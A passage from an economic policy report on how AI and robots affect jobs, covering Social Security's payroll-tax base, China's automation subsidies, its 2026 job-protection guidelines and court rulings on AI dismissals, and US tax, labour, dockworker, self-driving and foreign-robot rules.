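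Better quality and free services are harder to measure. A person who uses a chatbot to understand a medical bill or draft a complaint benefits, but national output hardly changes. Korinek and colleagues leave such home uses out of their model. People don't need to own shares to benefit, and the gains could be large for those who can't afford a professional, provided the advice is right. However, these gains aren't income that people can spend on rent.

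### Social Security and a smaller wage base

Social Security relies mainly on a 12.4% payroll tax, half paid by the worker and half by the employer. Income from capital does not contribute directly.

In their 2025 report, Social Security's trustees projected that the retirement fund would run out in 2033, after which revenue would cover about 77% of promised benefits. Faster wage growth would help, but in the substantial scenario total labour income rises by only 1.4%, compared with 8.3% for output, so payroll-tax revenue would also rise by about 1.4%.

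Promised benefits might rise faster than revenue. New retirees' benefits depend on average wages, which are 9.7% higher in the extreme scenario than without AI. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher, because fewer people work. New pensions would therefore gradually become almost 10% larger, while revenue would hardly change. The effect would build up over decades, as each year's new retirees join the programme.

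Payroll-tax revenue could also fall outright. Korinek and colleagues describe a variant of the substantial scenario in which AI replaces more people, creates no new tasks for them and attracts less investment. Output still rises by 7.2%, but labour income falls by 4.3% of output, or about 7% of wages. Social Security collected about $1.3 trillion in payroll taxes in 2024, so a 7% loss would be roughly $90 billion a year.

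Social Security's revenue also depends on which workers get the remaining wages, because the payroll tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's earnings in 2026. If a software firm uses AI to replace a $70,000 support worker and pays the money to an engineer who already earns $300,000, total wages stay the same but Social Security loses $8,680 a year. If the extra pay goes to electricians and care workers instead, as in Korinek's scenarios, nearly all of it falls below the limit and is taxed.

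## How do China's institutions shape automation?

China's government promotes automation with targets, subsidies and cheap loans. In 2026 it also began trying to slow AI where it threatens many jobs, but this effort is much weaker. Local officials have money to spend on automation and targets to meet, while most of the new protections for workers are requests to employers.

### From national plans to the factory floor

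Made in China 2025, an industrial plan the government launched in 2015, made robots a priority. A roadmap for the plan aimed for Chinese brands to supply half of the industrial robots sold in China by 2020 and 70% by 2025. They fell far short of the first target, but the IFR puts their share at 57% in 2024, about double its level over the previous decade.

AI Plus is the government's programme to spread AI through all parts of the economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets its course to 2035. In the Chinese text, the programme's best-known targets, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, refer to the spread of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. Reuters' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption* instead describes them as rates of AI adoption across key sectors. Someone with an AI assistant on their phone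 might count towards the targets even if their employer hasn't changed how it operates.

More than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much they use it, since a factory with one camera that looks for defects could count the same as one run entirely by AI. Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026) reports that Citigroup calls Chinese adoption "widespread but still shallow".

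China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) to apply AI Plus to factories. The targets for 2027 include 100 industrial data sets, 500 showcase uses of AI and 1,000 benchmark firms for others to copy. The benchmark firms would be about 0.2% of China's roughly half a million industrial firms with annual revenue above 20 million yuan.

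The five-year plan to 2030 covers upgrading old industries and spreading digital technology. Provinces write their own versions, some with higher targets than the central government's. Chongqing, a municipality of about 32 million people, aims to reach the national target of 70% in 2026, a year before the deadline, and 80% in 2027. Its later AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), adds a goal of 250 billion yuan ($37 billion) for the size of its core AI industry in 2030. Guangdong took a more practical approach. It published a list of 30 types of AI use, ten of them in manufacturing, and told its agencies to find places to try them and to match suppliers with customers.

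Local officials have good reasons to outbid each other for industry, because their promotion depends partly on economic results and local governments keep half of the value-added tax that local businesses pay. It can therefore make sense for a city to offer a robot maker cheap land or pay part of a factory's equipment bill. State-owned banks, which do most of the lending, favour the same industries. In 2024 the central bank offered banks 500 billion yuan of cheap funding for loans to technology firms and for equipment upgrades. The finance ministry also paid one percentage point of the interest on many equipment loans.

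The earlier example of a $30,000 robot system shows roughly how much this help matters. At 8% interest, the system costs about $5.30 an hour, slightly too much for a factory whose workers cost $5. If the city pays a fifth of the price, the cost falls to about $4.50. A 4% loan would instead lower it to about $4.90. Either would be enough to persuade the factory to buy.

With the subsidy, the factory saves about 50 cents an hour and taxpayers pay 75 cents. The public is therefore subsidizing so-so automation, and the country loses about 25 cents an hour unless wider use makes later robots cheaper or better. Where integration costs $70,000, subsidizing only the robot makes little difference, because it lowers the hourly cost only from about $14 to $13.30.

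### What the subsidies achieved

Chinese subsidies have built large industries but have done little for the productivity of the firms that received them. In *Picking Winners?*, the economists Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied subsidies to China's listed companies from 2007 to 2018. The money tended to go to less productive firms, whose productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research or for upgrading equipment had no clear benefit for productivity. Subsidies did raise employment in the year firms received them, so local governments may have given them partly to support jobs.

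Governments often help firms that are already struggling, which could explain some of the slow growth. But if subsidised equipment had large benefits, some sign of them should have appeared. Three IMF economists, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao, estimated in 2025 that China's industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year, including cash, tax breaks, and cheap land and credit. They also estimated that it lowers productivity across the economy by about 1.2% because it draws workers and capital into less productive uses.

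The type of subsidy matters too. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur found that support for shipbuilding greatly raised China's share of the world market, but that subsidies for new shipyards were wasteful because they attracted many small, inefficient yards.

Robot making shows signs of the same problem. In 2016 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, warned of overinvestment in basic robots when China already had more than 40 industrial parks devoted to them. In November 2025 the government's main planning agency gave a similar warning about humanoids, which more than 150 Chinese companies were making. Even if those companies had made all of the roughly 7,000 large humanoids sold worldwide that year, they would have averaged fewer than 50 each.

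Overcapacity can still speed up automation, because robot makers that are short of customers cut their prices. In the solar industry, Chinese manufacturers built far more capacity than they could use, and the biggest of them lost money in 2024, while people around the world installed cheap panels at a record pace. If the same happens with robots, investors, banks and local taxpayers will bear the losses, and factories in China and abroad will get cheap machines.

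### The October 2026 guidelines

The State Council's General Office published its guidelines on AI and jobs on 23 October 2026. The labour ministry had promised such a document in January (People's Government of Hunan Province, *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). The table lists the main brakes on automation among the guidelines' 18 tasks and how much force each has.

| Subject | What the State Council wants | Force |
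|---|---|---|
| Jobs that are dangerous or short of workers | Introduce AI there first | Direction to officials, with no list of jobs |
| Labour-intensive industries | Control the scope, strength and pace of AI, and limit the harm to workers as far as possible | Direction to officials, with no limits or dates |
| Workers whom AI will affect | Firms give notice and help with a new job, during an "unemployment buffer period" | Voluntary |
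| AI projects in market-access fields that could cost many jobs | Officials assess the risk to jobs when they review the project | Required |
| Other AI projects | Officials assess the risk to jobs in light of local conditions | Discretionary |
| Insured workers who lose their jobs | Agencies pay benefits on time and in full | Already a legal duty |
| Monitoring | Agencies share data, run surveys and prepare for AI-related unemployment | Instruction to agencies |

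The required assessment is the strongest of the new restraints on automation, but it is narrow. It covers market access, which concerns businesses that need official permission to operate, probably including robotaxis. It probably wouldn't apply to a company that replaces its customer-service staff with software, because the company doesn't need permission to do so.

The State Council addressed the guidelines to provincial governments and ministries. The guidelines contain no penalties for firms and give workers no new right to enforce in court. They could still have an effect, since Chinese companies depend on officials for permits, land and loans and try to stay on good terms with them. But the same officials have to meet the AI Plus targets, and they can measure whether AI use has reached 70% but not whether an industry has adopted AI carefully enough.

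Much of the document still promotes AI. The State Council wants cheap AI tools for small firms, state investment funds for start-ups, new occupations such as AI trainer, and data-labelling work for inland provinces.

Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government institute, suggested a more precise rule in Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Wei wants regulators to restrict job displacement that is unnecessary and brings no matching benefit to society. This is close to the economists' idea of so-so automation. But to apply the rule, officials would need to know what the machine really costs, which firms know much better than officials do, and what the displaced workers could earn elsewhere, which nobody knows very well.

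### The employment-first plan

The State Council's employment-first plan, released in June 2026, covers the whole labour market until 2030. It has nine priority areas, including stable employment in labour-intensive industries and more jobs in services (Huang, 2026, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan*). Officials are to assess how major policies and projects will affect jobs and to be cautious about any policy that would clearly reduce employment.

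On AI, the plan mostly promotes start-ups and new kinds of work, along with research and early warnings about job losses. An instruction to slow AI down came only four months later, in the October guidelines, so the government seems to have become more worried over the summer, or at least more willing to say so.

The government has been firmer with the companies it owns. In May it told them to raise the share of new staff they recruit on campus by over five percentage points, according to *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring* (Li, 2026). A state-owned bank might use AI for its paperwork and still hire graduates it doesn't need. This helps the graduates, but most urban jobs are in private firms, which have received no such order.

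Nie Riming, an economist whom Huang interviewed, considered the employment plan comprehensive but said employment is "ultimately a growth issue". About 70% of China's unemployed young people are graduates, according to Nie, and laid-off workers in their fifties with little education often stay out of work for a long time. A rule about how firms treat their current employees does little for either group.

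### The dismissal cases

Chinese employers need a legal reason to dismiss a worker. Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law gives them one when a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The worker then gets severance pay, normally a month's wages for each year of service. A worker whose dismissal was unlawful can claim double. In Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, workers argued successfully that replacement by AI is not a major change of this kind.

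The Hangzhou worker, Zhou, joined a technology company in November 2022 and earned 25,000 yuan ($3,640) a month checking the output of AI models. When AI took over that work, the company offered Zhou a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract, offering 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, an arbitration panel and two courts ruled the dismissal unlawful and supported Zhou's claim for more. Zhou's job, which lasted less than three years, was similar to the data labelling work that the State Council hopes will create jobs inland.

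A man in Beijing who had collected map data by hand since 2009 lost his job in late 2024, after his employer switched to automated collection and closed his department. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), he won double severance at arbitration and in two courts. The employer had too little evidence that it had tried to agree on a new contract with him. For 15 years of service, double severance would be about 30 months' pay, unless his pay was high enough for the legal cap to apply.

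The Guangzhou case involved a graphic designer, Wei, who had worked for a technology company for more than three years. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* reports that the company paid Wei 41,000 yuan in severance and the courts ordered it to pay another 35,000 ($5,200). The judge said companies should offer training or another post before ending a contract.

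The reasoning was similar in all three cities. A major change has to come from outside the firm's normal business decisions, and under Beijing's guidance it also has to be unforeseeable. Adopting AI is a choice a firm makes to stay competitive, so the firm should bear the risk. But the Hangzhou court gave relocations and mergers as typical major changes, and companies usually choose those too. A firm whose competitors have all adopted AI may also feel it has little choice.

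These rulings make it more expensive to replace a worker but don't prevent it. If Wei's 76,000 yuan in total was double the legal severance, Wei earned around 10,000 yuan a month, and the ruling cost the company about three and a half months' extra pay. The company would recover that within a few months if software fully replaced Wei. The cost deters companies much more when the worker has served for a long time, like the Beijing map worker, or when AI saves only a little.

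### Do the cases bind other courts?

Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) describes the rulings as a significant precedent, but other courts don't have to follow them. *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, from the legal blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, explains how China ranks published cases. "Guiding cases", which the country's highest court selects, have the most authority, and judges are supposed to follow them. "Reference cases" in a national database come next. "Typical cases" rank lower and serve as guidance and policy signals.

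The Hangzhou and Beijing cases are typical cases published by a city court and a city labour bureau, so they rank below even the highest court's typical cases. Chinese judges also seldom cite past cases, and in 2020 only about one case in 13,000 mentioned a guiding case.

The rulings carry more weight in their own cities. The Hangzhou court hears appeals from the city's district courts, whose judges know it could overturn a contrary ruling. In 2024, Beijing's high court and arbitration commission had also set out a general definition of a major change. Elsewhere, a company's lawyers would probably still advise against using Article 40, since courts in three big cities have rejected the argument and the central government clearly wants fewer layoffs.

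### What employers do instead

Employers have other legal ways to cut jobs. They can agree with a worker to end the contract, or they can use Article 41. It allows mass layoffs after "major technological innovation" if the firm still has too many staff after changing their contracts, and it covers cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce. A company that replaces 200 people may therefore have a clearer legal route than one that replaces a single designer.

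Reuters reports that job cuts above 10% of a firm's workforce need government approval. The law itself requires firms to consult the union or staff and report the plan to the labour authorities, though a local official who dislikes the plan may well be able to delay it. Bloomberg reports that the government has also warned employers, especially technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopt AI. Such a private warning probably worries a large company more than a few months of extra severance.

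Many firms avoid attention by making small cuts. Nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising told Reuters about quiet layoffs at their companies. One internet firm in Hangzhou began dropping contractors in March 2026 after ordering staff to use AI agents, and also reduced graduate hiring. A studio that makes short dramas for phones cut its production groups from 30 or 40 people to about 10. Fortune (2026) describes a larger cut, in which a Beijing programmer lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could replace human coders.

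Nine interviews can't show how common this is, but firms have an incentive to behave this way. The dismissal rules protect people with employment contracts, but a company can end an agency worker's assignment or leave a junior post empty without having to defend a dismissal. Protection for current staff may therefore push more of the adjustment onto graduates, who already have high unemployment. Citigroup also estimates that young workers are more exposed. It considers 13.6% of jobs held by people in their twenties at high risk from AI, compared with 9.6% of all Chinese jobs, or about 70 million.

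### Union, hukou and unemployment insurance

Eli Friedman, a Cornell University professor who studies Chinese labour, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity and the interest "to rigorously enforce its own laws". If so, workers' legal protection depends heavily on whether they can defend themselves, and most have little power to do so.

The All-China Federation of Trade Unions is the only union organisation Chinese law allows. It answers to the Communist Party, and managers often run its branches inside companies. Workers have no protected right to strike, so they can't easily block a new machine or demand a share of the money it saves. This makes automation faster and leaves more of the gain with employers.

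The union does have some influence within the government. In June 2026 its newspaper, the Workers' Daily, published an editorial urging caution about AI that serves only to reduce the use of labour and calling for unions to have more say. Bloomberg described the editorial as unusually blunt. Four months later the State Council adopted a similar line on labour-intensive industries, but it gave unions no power to stop or delay a project. The employment-first plan promotes collective talks on wages, but these help workers less when they can't strike if the talks fail.

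Hukou further weakens migrants' bargaining position. In many large cities, a migrant family's access to local schools depends partly on a record of social insurance payments, which losing a job can interrupt. Migrants whose children might lose a school place have a strong reason to accept a pay cut or a worse job. Hukou's effect on the speed of automation is less clear. It keeps some people from moving to factory cities, which raises wages there and gives firms more reason to buy robots. But the migrants who do come are cheaper to employ because they have few alternatives, which gives firms less reason to replace them. In its employment-first plan, the State Council promises to remove hukou barriers gradually but gives no dates.

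Unemployment insurance gives workers little time to look for a better job. It covered about 246 million people at the end of 2024, a third of everyone in work. Benefits are below the local minimum wage and last two years at most. Zhou, the Hangzhou worker, could have expected benefits of about a tenth of the old salary. Workers must contribute for at least a year to qualify, so a graduate looking for a first job gets nothing.

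The State Council wants to extend unemployment insurance and bring more platform workers into the urban pension scheme and an injury insurance trial. These measures would probably help displaced workers more than advance notice of dismissal would. But the guidelines only "encourage and support" platform workers to join the pension scheme, and offer no money towards their contributions.

### Why the gains spread slowly

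Household consumption is only about 40% of China's GDP, compared with more than two-thirds in the United States, partly because the institutions that speed up automation also hold down consumption. Local governments earn tax from production, so they prefer to subsidise factories rather than pensions. Families with poor insurance save in case they fall ill or lose their jobs, and workers with little bargaining power get less of the extra output.

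Weak household spending matters for displaced workers because most of their new jobs would have to come from services. A robot can make a car factory much more productive, but that creates work for cooks, carers and hairdressers only if households have money to spend on them. If the factory exports the extra cars, much of the money customers save, and much of the new service work it pays for, will be in other countries.

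### Faster, slower or in a different direction?

China's institutions almost certainly speed up the adoption of factory robots overall. Subsidies and cheap loans make robots affordable even where wages are low, and workers can do little to resist. Without this support, China would still have installed many robots, because it has huge electronics and car industries and a shrinking workforce. But Chinese factories install nine times as many robots as American ones, even though, by the earlier cost comparison, American factories have more to gain from them.

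AI software in offices gets a similar push but faces somewhat stronger constraints. A manager at a Chinese financial technology company told Reuters that private firms will have to accept "some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs. Some firms are still pressing employees to adopt AI quickly. An engineer at one technology giant said his manager had begun ranking employees by how much AI they used. Firms may therefore adopt AI quickly but reduce their permanent staff only gradually, making most of their savings by hiring fewer people.

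The most ambitious part of the October guidelines is redirecting AI towards work that people don't want or can't do safely. Cai (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that cutting labour is not the only way to raise productivity and that law and policy should influence what AI developers aim for. So far China has spent little on this. Its equipment loans and local subsidies mostly go to factories and technology firms, while the worst shortages of care are in villages where old people can't pay for it. A fund that paid care homes to buy lifting aids and hire staff would do more to redirect automation than a general instruction to prioritise jobs that are short of workers.

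The guidelines include a survey of how far AI has spread and which jobs it has created or replaced. If the government publishes results by occupation, they will show whether AI is spreading faster among welders and carers than among clerks.

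## How do American institutions shape automation?

American firms usually need no one's permission to replace workers with machines, and the tax code makes the machines cheaper. The strongest limits on automation are local or confined to one industry, such as a dockworkers' contract or a city's rules on driverless cars. In 2026 the federal government also restricted foreign robots, even though it wants factories to automate.

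### Private money

Private investors influence automation more in the United States than in China. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's funding.

Investors tend to prefer software to robots because it needs less capital and pays off sooner. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) describes the US military as one of the main backers of robot hardware. The military requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year and $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027. But it pays for research and specialised machines and doesn't help companies scale up robots for civilian use. American funding therefore speeds up AI in offices more than robots in nursing homes.

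### Dismissal at will

In every state except Montana, employers can generally dismiss a worker for any reason other than those the law specifically forbids, such as race or union activity. Unlike a Chinese employer, an American company that replaces a designer with software doesn't have to show that its circumstances have changed, and federal law requires no severance pay.

The main federal notice rule is the WARN Act of 1988, which covers employers with at least 100 staff. They must give 60 days' notice if they close a site with 50 or more workers, or lay off 500 or more people at one site. Layoffs of 50 to 499 people require notice only if those people make up at least a third of the site's staff. An insurer with 3,000 people in one building could therefore replace 400 with software without giving notice under the federal law. Some states have stricter rules. New York requires 90 days'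 notice and covers smaller firms, and New Jersey also requires severance pay in mass layoffs.

At-will employment, which makes workers easy to dismiss, doesn't necessarily lead firms to buy more machines. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied the effects of state court rulings that made some dismissals unlawful. After the rulings, fewer workers joined or left firms, and factories used more capital per worker. One explanation is that a worker who is hard to dismiss is riskier to hire, so a firm may buy a machine instead. Autor, Kerr and Kugler called their findings tentative, partly because employment also grew. At-will employment probably affects how quickly firms cut staff after adopting a technology more than whether they adopt it.

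### Why the tax code favours machines

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective tax rate on labour is 25.5 to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and moving to them would raise employment by 4%.

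When labour is taxed more heavily than machines, a firm can save money by choosing a machine that uses more resources than a worker would. Suppose a worker would do a job for $21 an hour after tax, and taxes raise the firm's cost to $30. A machine costs $27 an hour to make and run, plus $1 of tax. The firm saves $2 an hour by choosing the machine, although the machine uses $6 an hour more in real resources.

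The rate on equipment was so low after 2017 because firms could deduct its full cost in the year they bought it. This tax break was shrinking and would have ended in 2027, but the 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made the full deduction permanent for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. The law also let firms immediately deduct the cost of domestic research and software development and, for a few years, of new factory buildings.

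Congress did not change payroll taxes, though temporary deductions for tips and overtime help some workers. If the tax rate on equipment is again about 5%, the gap between it and the rate on labour is roughly 20 to 28 percentage points. This figure is extrapolated from the 2020 estimate, and the true rate on equipment varies with how a firm finances the purchase.

The tax break on a single machine is fairly small. A firm that deducts the full price of a $100,000 robot immediately saves $21,000 in corporate tax that year. If it spread the deductions over the ordinary seven-year schedule, the tax savings would be worth about $17,400 today, at 8% interest. Immediate deduction is worth about $3,600 more, or 3.6% of the robot's price. Most of the tax gap between machines and workers comes from taxes on wages.

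Even so, firms respond to these tax breaks. Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, estimated that earlier versions raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10% in 2001–2004 and 17% in 2008–2010, and that small firms responded nearly twice as strongly as large ones.

The evidence that tax breaks lead firms to replace workers is weaker. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis et al., 2021) found that factories that benefited more from faster tax deductions bought more equipment and hired more people, but average pay and productivity did not rise. *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, 2021) found that firms added skilled workers and later cut routine jobs, with no clear change in total employment.

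These results make it hard to argue that the tax break mainly destroys jobs at the firms that use it. But they don't rule out the losses that Acemoglu and colleagues predict, because the growing factories may take work from their competitors, as some Chinese firms with robots did.

### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have slowed automation more directly than almost any other group of American workers. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without union labour. About 45,000 members went on strike on 1 October and closed ports from Maine to Texas.

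The strike ended after three days, when employers offered to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. The two sides agreed on automation in January 2025, and union members approved the contract the next month. The contract runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated terminals but lets employers bring in some semi-automated equipment if they guarantee union jobs. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had backed the union and said the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers.

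The contract restricts automation but also increases the incentive to automate. By the earlier rule of thumb, each extra dollar of hourly labour cost justifies spending about $5,700 more on a system that does 2,000 hours of work a year. A $24 hourly raise therefore justifies spending about $137,000 more. When the contract ends, employers will have a much stronger reason to demand automation than they had in 2024.

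How much the economy loses when the union blocks port automation depends on how well automated ports work. McKinsey found in 2018 that automation lowered ports' operating costs but reduced their productivity by 7 to 15%. If American ports had the same experience, the union would be blocking mostly so-so automation. Newer systems may do better, but a six-year contract makes it harder to find out whether they do.

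Few other workers could win such a contract, since only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union and most lack the leverage that comes from being able to close a port. Strong unions don't always keep robots out. Germany has stronger unions than the United States and more robots per factory worker. High union wages make machines more attractive to employers, and workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to resist them.

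### Rules for self-driving vehicles

State rules affect where driverless vehicles can operate. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating them, and it did not require a state permit until it passed a law in 2025. Aurora chose Texas for its first driverless truck runs. California requires a paid robotaxi service to get permits from two agencies. It also long barred driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, although in 2025 officials proposed lifting that ban.

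Permits also let regulators stop a company quickly. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business just over a year later.

Some places require a person in self-driving cars. In August 2025, New York City allowed Waymo to begin testing up to eight cars, each with a trained specialist at the wheel. Boston city councillors also proposed requiring a human safety operator. Such rules may prevent accidents while the technology is new, but they remove the saving in labour even if the car drives perfectly.

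Federal rules can have the same effect by accident. When a truck breaks down, its driver has to set out warning devices on the road within ten minutes, which a driverless truck can't do. Aurora asked regulators to accept flashing lights on the cab instead.

### Licences, lawsuits and small firms

More than a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence. Many licensing laws require a qualified person to make certain decisions, so software can prepare the work but can't finish it. States are starting to take different approaches to AI. Utah began a trial in January 2026 that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions, a task Anthropic had not seen anyone do with Claude. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, though therapists may still use AI for administrative work.

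Licensing can protect patients from bad advice and professionals from competition. Licensing probably has little effect on how many doctors use AI, since a doctor can use it and sign the result. It matters more for whether a clinic can treat more patients with the same number of doctors.

The risk of lawsuits slows automation wherever machines can hurt people. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered the company to pay $243 million. Firms can insure against such risks, but insurers need to know how often accidents happen. If a robot fleet causes one $10 million award for every 10 million hours of work, liability adds only $1 to the cost of each hour. Agility's robots had worked about 65,000 hours, far too few to tell whether such awards would be that rare.

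Small firms often lack the staff to choose and maintain a robot. A US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, covering 2016 to 2018, found that about 2% used robots, although those firms employed about 16% of workers. Firms without robots most often said the technology did not suit their business, so better financing alone would not persuade most of them to adopt it.

Some firms still have trouble financing automation. A firm without taxable profits gains little at first from a larger tax deduction, and a bank may not want a specially fitted robot as security for a loan. The federal Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers, costs about $175 million a year, or about $730 for each of roughly 240,000 firms. That is less than an engineer would charge for a day or two of work. The White House proposed ending the programme in its 2026 budget.

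### The July 2026 robot ban

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market. The agency regulates devices that emit radio signals, and most electronic products need its approval before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC acted because a group of agencies convened by the White House had found that foreign robots could spy on Americans, expose infrastructure to hackers or leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

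Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* reports that most humanoids sold in the United States come from abroad, particularly China. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the ban applies to humanoids and other ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, can move around at a distance from their operator, and have sensors, a data connection and control software. Warehouse robots, delivery robots, robot dogs and many household robots fit that description.

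The ban does not cover fixed industrial robots, which do most of the automated work in American factories. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists the main kinds of factory arm among the exclusions. Self-driving cars, drones and medical devices are also outside the ban, though other rules restrict some of them.

It also applies only to new models. The FCC (2026) says that people can keep using robots they already own, shops can keep importing and selling models it has already approved, and the federal government can buy any model. Skadden (2026) adds that companies may still import small batches of prototypes for testing.

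A robot counts as foreign if it fails the test in the Buy American Act, a procurement law. To pass, it has to be made in the United States, and American parts have to account for more than 65% of the cost of all its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allies such as Japan and Germany count as foreign. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says that a commercially available off-the-shelf product can also qualify. If regulators accept that for robots, ordinary commercial models assembled in the United States from mostly foreign parts might pass.

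Other manufacturers can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must submit a plan for moving production to the United States, including how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. The rule is partly an industrial policy, since it offers manufacturers access to American customers in return for building factories in the country.

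The ban has already caused problems for another American industrial policy. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that Intel feared it could not get updates for its machines, which could hinder US chip production. The FCC already allowed software updates that protect users, but not hardware changes. On 22 October, the agency gave Intel a one-year waiver (Reuters, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*, 2026). Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes it as the first permission to modify the hardware of an already approved robot.

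The ban will probably slow adoption most among firms that use a robot for only part of the day. Suppose the $30,000 system from the earlier examples is an import and the closest American equivalent costs $100,000. If the robot replaces 2,000 hours of human work a year, both systems are cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker. At 1,000 hours, only the import is cheaper, so a firm that can't buy it has no reason to automate.

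The ban's effect should be small at first because approved models remain on sale. It will grow as those models become outdated, unless American manufacturers cut their prices. A robot with cameras and a network connection can map a building, which is a real security concern, but banning robots from every country is a poorly targeted response.

### The October proclamation on robot imports

The government is still deciding what to do about the industrial robots that the FCC did not restrict. On 28 October 2026, after a Commerce Department investigation that began in September 2025, Trump signed a proclamation covering robots, industrial machinery and their parts (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). It relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

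The proclamation orders the commerce secretary and the US trade representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and update the president within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. It sets no new tariffs, but if the talks fail, Trump may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production.

American factories would struggle to avoid a tariff on imported machine tools by buying domestic ones. Sun (2026) estimates in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. To replace all these imports, American production would have to grow by 63 to 83%. For some precision machines, Sun could not confirm that any American company makes them in volume.

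A tariff could easily outweigh the tax break for equipment. At an illustrative rate of 25%, the duty on a $100,000 imported robot would be $25,000, or about $19,750 after the firm deducts it from taxable profit, which is more than five times the $3,600 gain from immediate deduction. The robot's cost would rise from about $17.50 to $20.60 an hour before tax, still well below $30. Many firms would therefore buy it anyway, but those that use robots less or pay lower wages might not. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that critics of the tariffs made the same general point about equipment costs.

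Some machinery already faces tariffs because of the metal it contains. Thompson Hine (2026) reports that a June proclamation set rates of 15% on certain industrial equipment and 10% on some equipment made mostly with American steel or aluminium, until the end of 2027. More tariffs could follow. AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026) reports that the government proposed broader duties in November in response to alleged overcapacity abroad.

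A protected home market could eventually help American robot makers grow and cut their costs, but that would take years and require imported machine tools and parts. Meanwhile, uncertainty alone can delay purchases, because a factory that orders a robot in early 2027 may not know what it will cost when it arrives.

### Reporting AI layoffs

Few American employers have to say whether AI caused a layoff. In March 2025 New York made the most direct attempt to find out, by adding a question to its mass-layoff form about whether technology or automation contributed. More than 100 companies filed notices over roughly the next year, and according to press reports none ticked the box.

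That result doesn't rule out layoffs caused by AI. A company that blames AI for layoffs risks bad publicity, and it can usually give another reason, such as a reorganisation. In announcements to investors, however, it may have reason to cite AI, which sounds better than weak sales. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI, less than 5% of the total.

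In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The number of unfilled positions matters most, because AI seems to affect young Americans mainly through reduced hiring. It is also the hardest to check, because it is hard to prove why a company didn't advertise a job.

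### Retraining and unemployment insurance

The United States spends about 0.1% of its GDP on training and other help for job-seekers, much less than most rich countries. The main federal grant to states for displaced workers is about $1.1 billion a year. McKinsey forecasts that 11 million Americans may have to change occupations over a decade, or 1.1 million a year, so the grant would provide about $1,000 for each of them. A separate programme for workers displaced by trade stopped accepting new applications in 2022 and had never covered workers displaced by automation alone.

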